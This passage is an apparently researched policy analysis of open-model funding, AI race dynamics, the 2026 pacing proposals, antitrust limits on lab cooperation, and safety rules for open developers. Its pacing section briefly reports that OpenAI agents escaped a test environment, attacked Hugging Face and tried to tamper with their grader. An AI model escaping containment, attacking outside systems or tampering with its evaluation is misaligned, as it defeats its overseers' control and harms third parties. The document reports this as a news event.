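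Amazon funds Ergo alone and can easily afford it. The company made a profit of $20.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026). Its customers had said they were worried that new American rules might block Chinese models or force companies to disclose their use. Ergo gives these customers an alternative they can run in Amazon's cloud. Amazon could end its support if Ergo brought in too little extra cloud business, or if Amazon's leaders changed their minds, as they did about the AI laboratory they closed in July.

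### Charging the companies that resell a model

Ergo's licence is also an attempt to make some users pay. ABC Money notes that it restricts resale by companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue. Under a revenue-sharing licence, large companies that sell access to a model give its developer part of what they earn, while a bank that runs the model for its own staff pays nothing.

Brand says that everyone switched to open licences after DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025, but that developers are now returning to licences with revenue limits. He considers this a step backwards because the legal work puts customers off. He isn't neutral, since he works for Prime Intellect, which contributes to Nemotron. Lambert wants to know whether the labs think revenue sharing is working, since that will help determine whether they keep releasing open models.

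Revenue sharing may not work. To recover $2 billion from a 10 percent share, a developer needs other companies to sell $20 billion worth of access to its model. The money also arrives only after training, so somebody still has to pay for the model first and bear the risk that it fails.

Revenue sharing can also weaken competition between hosts. If Amazon and a rival both charge $3 per million output tokens for the same model, and the rival owes Amazon 10 percent, the rival keeps $2.70 while Amazon keeps all $3. The rival then has less room to cut its price, so the model does less to hold down what closed labs charge. A higher fee would recover the training cost sooner but make this problem worse.

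### Which arrangements could last

In the example, funding must meet four conditions. Someone must commit enough money before training starts, and no contributor should lose its money because others withdraw. Those who benefit must have a reason to pay, unless one sponsor is willing to pay for everyone, and there must be money for the next model.

| Arrangement | Enough money before training | Safe if others don't pay | Handles free riding | Money for the next model |
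|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Nemotron | Yes | Yes | Nvidia covers everyone | While it helps to sell chips |
| Amazon's Ergo | Yes | Yes | Amazon covers most users | While it brings in cloud business |
| Thinking Machines and Reflection | Yes, but not for a frontier model so far | No, if investors leave | Only by selling other services | Until investors want a return |
| Revenue-sharing licence alone | No | No | Large resellers pay | Only if resale is large |
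| Consortium with refundable pledges | If enough firms sign | Yes | Only with benefits for members | Only if the contract covers it |

Nvidia and Amazon come closest to solving the ten firms' problem, but neither has solved it, because each gains enough from open models to pay without the ten firms. Their success is good evidence that a rich company with something else to sell will fund an open model, but almost no evidence that a group of customers would.

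A consortium could meet all four conditions if it combined several of these arrangements. Customers would make refundable pledges, pay one developer in cash and use the model without a fee. Large companies outside the group would pay to resell it. Some free riding would remain, because an outside company that ran the model only for its own staff would pay nothing.

The contract would also have to cover more than one model. In the example, a firm that committed to the first three models would promise $950 million over about a year and gain $550 million if all went well. That would protect the project against firms withdrawing after the first release, but few boards would promise so much when they can't know what AI will cost or be able to do a year later.

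Companies also have little reason to start negotiating while Amazon and Nvidia give models away. If both stopped, a consortium would need time to agree on terms, hire a developer and train a model, while existing open models fell further behind. Customers could shorten that delay by signing refundable pledges in advance, which would take effect only if no sponsor released a comparable model by an agreed date.

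## Whether leading labs can cooperate without forming a cartel

A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to raise prices, limit output or divide up customers. Banks and hospitals that fund an open model together run little risk of becoming one, because they buy AI and don't sell it. Labs that agree to slow down run a greater risk, because releasing fewer new models reduces output, whatever the reason. American law lets competitors do a lot of safety work together, but an agreement about speed is legally dangerous unless the government requires it.

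### How a race erodes safety

Competitive pressure can drive a race to the bottom on safety in other industries as well as AI. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* describes how Boeing, trying to catch up with Airbus, hid the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died as a result.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this problem in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In their model, n teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so choosing more safety slows a team down. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

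A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. Suppose all the teams choose the same safety level s, and one considers raising its level by a small amount x. It wins one race in n, so the extra safety is worth x/n to it. But its chance of winning falls by x/μ, and each victory it loses to a rival costs it e × s. Neither change is worth making when these effects balance, which happens at

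s = μ ÷ (n × e)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses full safety. With μ set at 1, the chance of disaster is as follows.

| Teams | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 8 | 87.5% | 75% | 50% |

In the formula, the risk depends on the number of teams (n) and the enmity between them (e) only through their product, so halving the enmity reduces the risk exactly as much as halving the number of teams. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous, which seems to favour having fewer labs, but labs could reduce the risk just as much by trusting one another more, without any of them leaving the market.

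The risk also depends on what the teams know. If they can see one another's abilities, the leader keeps just enough of its lead to stay ahead of the second team and uses the rest for safety. Adding teams usually narrows the lead and raises the risk. At full enmity, the chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 80 percent with four. But if each team knows only its own ability and enmity is very low, adding teams can reduce the risk. When enmity is 0.05, the risk falls from about 37 percent with two teams to about 31 percent with five, because the best of five teams is likely to be more able and can take more precautions.

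These results depend on a single race with one prize. Real labs release model after model, and a lab that comes second still has customers. Mark Zuckerberg argued in September that labs already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because nobody will buy a dangerous product, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. That incentive is weaker when the harm falls on someone other than the customer, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

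The model also leaves out the abuse of power. A single team has nobody to race, so it chooses full safety and the chance of disaster is zero. Even if that team had a 30 percent chance of using its AI to seize control of a country, the risk in the model would still be zero. Enmity covers only how much the teams dislike one another's victories, not what a winner might do to everyone else. The model is therefore good evidence that competition can reduce safety, but it isn't enough to decide whether a government should prefer one lab to four.

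### The pacing proposals of 2026

Several people at the leading labs asked for pacing in the second half of 2026, meaning a deliberate limit on how fast frontier capabilities advance. In a report of 4 June, Anthropic had already called on the major labs to slow down or temporarily pause. The company warned that within two years AI systems might design and train their own successors (recursive self-improvement). Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) questions the timing, because Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing a few days earlier.

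The idea of pacing AI development gained support after the attack on Hugging Face in July. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. They also tried to tamper with the system grading them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports.

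On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,324 signatures when Willison counted them on 2 August. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow down, but did not call for an immediate slowdown. They wrote that each company faced "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Anthropic's Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed, and both companies endorsed the letter within hours, according to Fortune (2026). Both also paused some of their training that summer, so a lab can slow down alone for a short time.

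In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed a plan in three stages. First, independent evaluators would work permanently inside each lab, with access like an employee's. He said Anthropic would admit them whether or not other labs did. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits. For example, if a model could break into software at a certain rate, its developer would have to pass specified safety checks before continuing. The labs might also limit training compute or the use of AI to improve AI. Finally, democratic countries would seek an agreement that included China.

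Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei the same day. Altman also promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump rejected a slowdown and called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "HOAX". Later that month he signed a one-page voluntary accord with the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, the companies committed to monitor models, empower an internal verification team, accept an outside auditor and give a board committee oversight. The accord set no deadlines or penalties and named no auditors.

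Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, moved from agreements between labs to legislation. He proposed five elements, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
- independent tests, with government power to block unsafe models
- embedded evaluators
- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps build its successor
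- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances further

He also said that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. He still opposed a general pause, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have gone further and proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

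Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but doubts that tests and risk reports would restrain a company determined to get around them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he asks who would audit the reports and decide whether they were good enough. He adds that the labs, to protect their trade secrets, haven't given embedded evaluators the full access they promised.

### Who gains from a slower frontier

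The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing would let the leading labs spend less on training without fear that a more aggressive competitor would overtake them. For example, suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $200 million a month, after inference costs, until the lab replaces it. If the lab replaces it after six months, it makes a profit of $200 million. If all the labs agree to wait nine months, it makes a profit of $800 million.

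The lab earns that much only if customers have no good alternative. A six-month pause that bound only American labs could erase most of their lead over Chinese open-weight models. A voluntary slowdown is therefore a poor way to protect the leaders unless something also slows the companies behind them. Amodei's proposed limits on chip exports and distillation would slow Chinese developers. The charge that he is protecting Anthropic is stronger against a slowdown combined with these limits than against a slowdown alone.

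A legal requirement to have embedded evaluators could also burden smaller American companies. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes the evaluators as a way of raising rivals' costs, in which Anthropic accepts a constraint and then asks governments to impose it on everyone else. If evaluators cost each lab $50 million a year, a lab with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.5 percent of its revenue on them, while a lab with $100 million would spend half. This unequal burden is a good reason to exempt small developers, but it doesn't show that the evaluators are useless.

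Some critics care more about who would decide the pace of AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and he doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. Mowshowitz accepts in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that pacing necessarily gives some group collective power over AI's path. The November plan gives elected governments more of that power than an agreement between chief executives would, though companies would still have better information than the officials supervising them.

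### Verification and China

Any limit on the speed of AI development needs something inspectors can measure. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares Amodei's proposed limit on self-improvement with nuclear treaties. In 1963, governments banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground tests, which they could not reliably detect from a distance. Later agreements limited missiles, which satellites could count. From outside, a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same as one where a model is answering users' questions.

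Embedded evaluators could solve part of this problem in the United States. They could examine training records, see which model wrote the code for the next one and check that a lab had waited 90 days. An agreement with China would need inspectors with similar access to Chinese labs, and the Chinese government would presumably want its own inspectors in American ones. Each side would fear that the other was using inspections to steal its methods. Counting chips from outside would be less intrusive, but inspectors would still need to know whether a lab was using its chips to train models or to serve customers.

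Amodei suggests four levels of cooperation with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The lower levels are more plausible because neither country has to give up its competitive position. But he asks China to cooperate while asking the United States to widen its lead by restricting chips and distillation. China Daily, a state newspaper, called his plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*).

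The New Indian Express describes a model of a race between two players, built by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Both players may pause, both may race, or the leader may pause while the follower rushes to catch up. In the fourth case, both want to pause but each fears the other will cheat, as in the milder of the two labs' choices about releasing weights.

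Amodei seems to fear the fourth case, and wants export controls to stop China from advancing during a pause. According to the newspaper, however, the fourth case ends in the model when the follower becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it loses access to chips. Chip controls could still limit how far China got during a pause. But if the model is right, the United States might do more to bring China into an agreement by sharing evidence about dangerous incidents, which Amodei's September essay covered in a single sentence.

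### What Section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law of 1890, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". A lab that decides by itself to delay a model has not broken this law, because there is no agreement. If three labs promise one another to delay, a court must decide whether their agreement restrains competition unreasonably.

Courts judge agreements between competitors in two ways. They treat some, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal per se, meaning the companies lose whatever their motives or the effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight, a law firm, thinks the choice between these standards would decide a case about labs agreeing to slow AI development. A bare agreement to limit output is normally illegal per se, and a joint slowdown could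 look like one.

A good safety reason may not protect an agreement between AI labs from antitrust law. In a 1978 case, the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it rested on the idea that competition itself was harmful. The argument that labs must slow down because competition makes them careless is very similar.

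Labs can argue that antitrust law allows some cooperation. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, says that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and that the law protects limits necessary to a legitimate collaboration. The Supreme Court has also accepted that sports teams must agree on some rules, because without them there would be no matches to sell. But labs can sell models without agreeing on anything, so the comparison with sports is weak unless an unsafe race would destroy the market.

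The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring antitrust cases. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers argue a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They accept that each company may slow down by itself.

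The plaintiffs rely on the other leaders' public statements supporting Amodei, but agreeing with an essay isn't a promise to delay a model. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* also reports that Amodei had asked the government to mediate or to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety discussions. Evidence of private commitments would make the case much stronger. But John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the labs created trouble for themselves by talking about a slowdown. He thinks they should have described a joint effort to write safety protocols, with later releases as a consequence.

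### Sharing findings and agreeing on releases

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines which kinds of cooperation are most likely to break the law. Its analysis and the lawyers' general rules together suggest roughly the following.

| What competing labs agree on | Legal risk in the United States |
|---|---|
| Sharing test methods, known attacks and reports of incidents | Low, if they leave out prices and product plans |
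| Doing safety research together | Usually low, under the rule of reason |
| Delaying releases or pausing training together | High, possibly illegal per se |
| Setting a minimum price for safer models | Very high, illegal per se |
| Giving each lab its own type of customer | Very high, illegal per se |
| Deciding together which outsiders get access | Depends on the reason and on whom they exclude |

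Cooperating on safety can reveal commercially sensitive information. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones already released. Testing unreleased models would be more useful for safety, but it could show each lab what the other was about to launch and when. In the race model, the leader also becomes less careful when it knows how far a rival has got. Labs could reduce both problems by sending unreleased models to an outside tester, who would tell competitors about any new danger but not about the model's general performance or launch date.

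Felstead also considers four ways, proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in an earlier paper, to organise a pause after a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. If each lab pauses voluntarily under public pressure, there is little legal risk. A contract that obliges all the labs to pause carries considerable risk. A shared auditor, with whom each lab signs a separate agreement, gives the labs a better legal argument than such a contract does, though one lab's failed test would still stop the others' work. If a law requires the pause, obeying it doesn't violate antitrust law. Amodei's November plan is of this last kind, so most of it would need no antitrust exemption.

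European law raises similar problems. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Huijts, in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, thinks carefully structured talks on safety standards may be lawful if they don't keep competitors out. According to Clubic, the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they had worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI labs could make the same mistake if they agreed on a minimum safety standard and didn't leave each lab free to exceed it.

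### The case of Project Glasswing

In April, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Its members share technical details and good practice as they look for flaws in important software. Publishing those details too early would help attackers, and sharing them privately is close to the kind of cybersecurity cooperation that American agencies have approved.

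Access is more difficult. A security company with access to Mythos might find more flaws than a competitor without it, and win that competitor's customers. The British banks that had to wait for Mythos were at a similar disadvantage. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* describes an April ProMarket article that argued the project might break Section 1 and noted that AI companies had exaggerated security risks before to justify restricting models.

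The main legal defence is that a supplier acting alone may usually choose its customers. Anthropic's contracts with members are agreements, but they are between a supplier and its customers, so a court would probably apply the rule of reason. The case against the project would be much stronger if members helped decide which of their competitors could join, or if several labs agreed to restrict similar models.

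The security defence was also strongest at the beginning, when members could look for flaws before attackers had a similar model. It weakened in August, once anyone could download GLM-5.3. Anthropic could answer much of the criticism by publishing its conditions for membership, accepting every defender that met them, and ending the restriction once similar models were widely available.

### American guidance and proposals for a safe harbor

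Companies used to have written guidance on working with competitors. The guidelines, issued by the FTC and Justice Department in 2000, included "safety zones" for agreements unlikely to harm competition, such as those between companies that together held no more than 20 percent of a market. Research projects could also qualify if at least three independent efforts competed with them. The leading labs would struggle to meet either condition, because together they hold most of the frontier market.

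The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. They asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, and the comment period closed in May. They were still working on the replacement in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has said the withdrawal left "millions of businesses in the dark".

Ferguson is nevertheless suspicious of what the labs want. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning a way to keep competitors out. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division,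 offered to meet any lab with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, who held the same job under President Biden, said that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Altman has also said that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an exemption before beginning.

Woodward pointed to a 2014 statement in which the two agencies told companies that they could usually share technical information about cyberattacks. A similar statement on AI could cover vulnerabilities, misuse and incident reports. It would do less to help labs coordinate the pace of development, because the 2014 statement left out information like release dates and training plans. Labs can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department explains how it would probably respond to a particular plan. Neither a statement nor a letter would stop private plaintiffs like the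 four subscribers from suing.

Only Congress can provide that protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research, and companies that notify the government can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. The act doesn't cover agreements that restrict what members sell. Felstead suggests adding an exception for safety pauses that have a specific trigger and a time limit and that officials can review. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill that would protect companies when they share "information or assistance" to prevent or reduce risks from frontier models. "Assistance" is the less clear term, because a lab could try to apply it to a promise to another lab to delay its own model.

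Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that harm competition. Another feared that Congress would write rules that technology would soon make obsolete. Their view fits the legal position well, because labs already have considerable freedom to share safety findings. If the public wants frontier development to slow down, a law requiring that is safer than letting the labs arrange it privately.

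### Trading a safe harbor for open models

The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, proposes in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* that labs be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule in return for an antitrust safe harbor. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. The safe harbor would let labs cooperate on safety and against theft and distillation, while customers would get models that no lab could take away.

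The institute wants companies to build their products on American models instead of Chinese ones, but it argues that American developers release open models too irregularly for companies to plan around them. Chinese open-weight models made up 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5 percent for American models. US government tests found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests that used common jailbreaks, compared with 8 percent for American models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model tested, so a model can have open weights without having weak safeguards.

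The trade would also restore some of the competition that customers lose when labs delay their models together. Scheduled open releases would let other suppliers catch up during the delay, which would limit what the labs could charge. But the weights would also reach people who had not agreed to slow down, so the independent tests would have to be good.

A lab would join only if the safe harbor was worth more than the sales it would lose. For example, if legal protection is worth $300 million a year to a lab and publishing a capable model costs it $500 million, it will stay out. Amazon and Nvidia already publish weights and could join at little cost, but they are not the labs that most need to slow down. The labs with the strongest closed models would lose the most by joining.

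The value of the harbor depends on what it covers. If it covers only sharing information about threats, labs may not want to give up much for it, because Kanter and others think they can already do this legally. Clear guidance from the agencies would give them even less reason to. If the harbor also covers joint delays, the leading labs would have a stronger reason to accept the institute's trade, but the harbor would then protect a much more dangerous kind of agreement, the one that most worries antitrust enforcers.

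Congress or an agency would have to define "capable", because labs that set the standard together would be agreeing on the quality and timing of their products. One option is to require a model as good as the lab's best from nine months earlier. But Chinese open-weight models trail the frontier by only four to six months, so the American release would usually be behind them when it came out. With a three-month lag, the release could be ahead of them, but the lab would lose most of the period in which a closed model earns back its training cost. The institute itself says there is only a narrow range in which the released model is neither too weak to compete nor too costly for the lab.

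Even a weaker American model would help some buyers, such as a defence contractor that can't use Chinese models. In the earlier example of a $20 task, an open model that succeeded only half the time still lowered the maximum price a closed lab could charge by almost half. The standard would also need to cover model size and licence terms, or a lab could meet it with a model that few customers could afford to run or legally sell.

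If a lab keeps its legal protection after its model fails a test and has no further duty to publish, it gains by submitting models that are likely to fail. But if it loses the protection at once, it will press for easier tests. It would also lose its freedom to work with competitors just when someone has found a dangerous capability, when cooperation matters most.

A better rule would always protect the exchange of safety information, but would protect wider cooperation, such as joint delays, only if the labs published their models. A lab whose model failed would lose this wider protection unless it repaired the model or published the strongest version that could pass within a fixed period. As frontier models become more dangerous, that version might fall further behind the lab's best model, and customers would get less in return for letting the labs cooperate.

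## Safety rules that open developers can meet

An open developer controls a model until it publishes the weights and has very little control afterwards. It can follow a testing rule as well as a closed lab can, but a duty to recall dangerous models would in effect ban it from publishing models at all. Lawmakers can therefore end open development without mentioning it, but they can also write rules that cover open models and that their developers can meet.

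### Duties before and after publication

The following table sorts common safety duties by whether an open developer can perform them.

| Duty | Can an open developer perform it? |
|---|---|
| Test the model before release | Yes |
| Publish the results and a safety plan | Yes |
| Protect the weights from theft before release | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | Only those it hears about |
| Monitor every user | No, only users of its own service |
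| Withdraw a released model | No, it can only stop distributing it |
| Answer for every later modification | No, it can't see or prevent most of them |

Small differences in wording can determine whether open developers can comply with a safety rule. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which has not become law, would make large developers protect their "nonpublic" model weights. Without the word "nonpublic", a developer might break the law by publishing its weights. The bill also lists the release of weights among the changes that can require a new risk assessment. A lab that opened a previously closed model might therefore have to reassess the risks and publish a new report, but it could meet both requirements.

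A safety test has to match the way people will use the model. Testers can leave a closed model's filters on, because the public will use it with them. With an open model, testers should assume that some users will train away its refusals, so they need to do this themselves and measure what the model can then do. An open developer can arrange such a test, but its model is more likely to fail than a closed one.

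### Three developers and four rules

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a large closed lab earns $10 billion a year and releases four models. A small open lab earns $40 million a year, spends $500 million of its investors' money on development, and publishes one model close to the frontier. A university spends $200,000 adapting that model to summarise medical records, and publishes its version. A full safety test costs $5 million per model.

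A law that covers only AI companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue would apply to the large lab without driving anyone out of the market. But it wouldn't require anyone to test the small lab's model, which is nearly as capable as the large lab's and can't be recalled once released.

If every model needs the full test, the large lab pays $20 million, or 0.2 percent of its revenue. The small lab pays an eighth of its revenue but only 1 percent of its development budget, so investors who can afford the training can afford the test. The university would pay 25 times the cost of its project, so it would give up. The law could avoid this by letting the university rely on the small lab's test. If testers have already removed the model's refusals and still found it safe enough, most adaptations will add little risk. The university would need a new test only if it did something unusual,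 such as training the model on data about dangerous pathogens.

A large lab can easily meet a duty to withdraw a dangerous model within a day by switching off access. A small lab that releases its weights can take down the download page but can't delete other people's copies, so it must keep its weights private or leave the market. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants the government to be able to have a release "blocked or reversed". An open developer can hold back a release if ordered to, but it can't reverse a release once people have downloaded the weights.

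A weaker duty would require the small lab to stop distributing the model and to warn the companies that host it. The law could also require them to stop serving it. This might end much of the use of a very large model, because few people have enough chips to run one themselves. It would do little against a hostile state or a well-funded criminal group with its own copy.

Finally, suppose developers must pay for any harm that modified versions of their models cause. People might make 10,000 versions of the small lab's model, a modest figure given that AI Frontiers counted more than 160,000 versions of Alibaba's Qwen models in August 2025. If each version has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing $1 billion in damage, the expected cost is $10 million a year, a quarter of the lab's revenue. A single $1 billion claim would equal 25 years of its revenue. Few insurers would cover versions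 that neither they nor the lab can inspect. The large lab could survive such a claim, and it lets customers modify its model only on its own service, where it can inspect their changes.

| Rule | Large closed lab | Small open lab | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties only above $500 million in revenue | Stays | Stays, untested | Stays, untested |
| Full test of every model | Stays | Stays if its weights pass | Leaves, unless it can rely on the small lab's test |
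| Withdrawal within a day | Stays | Closes its weights or leaves | Must keep its version private |
| Liability for all modifications | Stays | Closes its weights or leaves | Must keep its version private |

The duty to withdraw and the liability rule would harm the university even if the law exempted it from both, because it would lose the open model it builds on.

There is a good argument for some developer liability. Without it, victims get nothing if the person who modified the model is anonymous or has no money, and the developer has less reason to be careful. A narrower rule would make the developer pay only if it had skipped reasonable precautions, such as checking how easily users could remove the model's refusals. The university would be liable for its own changes under the same rule. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) notes that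 courts have not yet decided whether releasing a model that later enables a large attack counts as negligence.

### The June order and the August framework

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told federal agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers of these models can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and can help officials select those partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used other powers to require a licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

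Participation is voluntary, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. They also advise developers to consider security clearances for their staff. A large lab can hire cleared specialists, but a small lab may have only a few dozen researchers, some of them foreign.

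On 4 August, the White House showed selected companies its review framework, which exempts open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* (The Straits Times) reports that the exemption includes Chinese models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that open-source AI had a "tremendous role" and that a regulatory regime would be out of date within 48 hours.

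*白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that the framework covers only closed American models with "state-of-the-art" hacking abilities, and that the White House and the labs may interpret this phrase differently. Open models might face review later if their abilities jump. This threshold has a serious weakness because it moves with the frontier. An open model that stays four months behind the leader never reaches it, even after it can do everything that worried officials about the leader four months earlier.

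Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 later that month. The exemption probably made no difference to that release, because a Chinese company could have declined a voluntary American review. It matters more for American models such as Amazon's Ergo, because the government could easily have asked Amazon to take part.

The six companies that signed the accord on 29 September promised to monitor their models during both training and deployment, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Nvidia, one of the six, can monitor deployment on its own cloud but not after someone downloads Nemotron. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. They must hire an external auditor by the end of that month and have minimum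 standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027.

### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That total includes the developer's later fine-tuning, according to the law's definitions as reproduced by the legal database CounselStack. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that includes measures to protect unreleased weights. Smaller developers above the computing threshold have lighter duties, mainly to publish a basic report on each new model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days.

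If the small lab used 2 × 10²⁶ operations, it would have these lighter duties and could meet them all. The university might have more than $500 million in revenue, especially if it runs a hospital, but the law doesn't cover it because its training used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 leaves room for open development because it doesn't require anyone to pass a test or recall a model. However, it wouldn't stop a lab from publishing a dangerous model if the lab completed the paperwork honestly.

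New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing changes with the legislature, and amendments in 2026 replaced the prohibition with duties modelled on California's. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than in California. Removing the prohibition helped open developers most, because a closed lab accused of taking an unreasonable risk could add filters or suspend access, while an open lab could do little after publishing a model. Illinois has since passed a similar law, SB 315.

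### Federal pre-emption

A federal law can pre-empt, or override, state laws, but as of early December none had done so for frontier AI safety. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement on pre-emption. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that neither the order nor the policy statement is a statute.

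The FRONTIER Act is the leading attempt to write a federal AI safety law. Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced it on 23 July. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the bill would replace their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have restricted state rules for three years. The research institute LawAI opposed that draft, but said a version with narrower pre-emption of state rules and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

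The FRONTIER Act uses the same 10²⁶ threshold as California but sorts developers by spending as well as revenue. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the tiers, measured over three years:

- A large developer has revenue above $50 million and spends at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year.
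- A very large developer has revenue above $5 billion and spends at least $10 billion. It must also let a licensed outside organisation assess its safety measures continuously.

The small lab earns $120 million and spends $1.5 billion in three years, so it would be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act but not under SB 53. The spending test makes sense, because a lab with rich investors and few customers can still build a dangerous model. The lab can perform all the duties in its tier.

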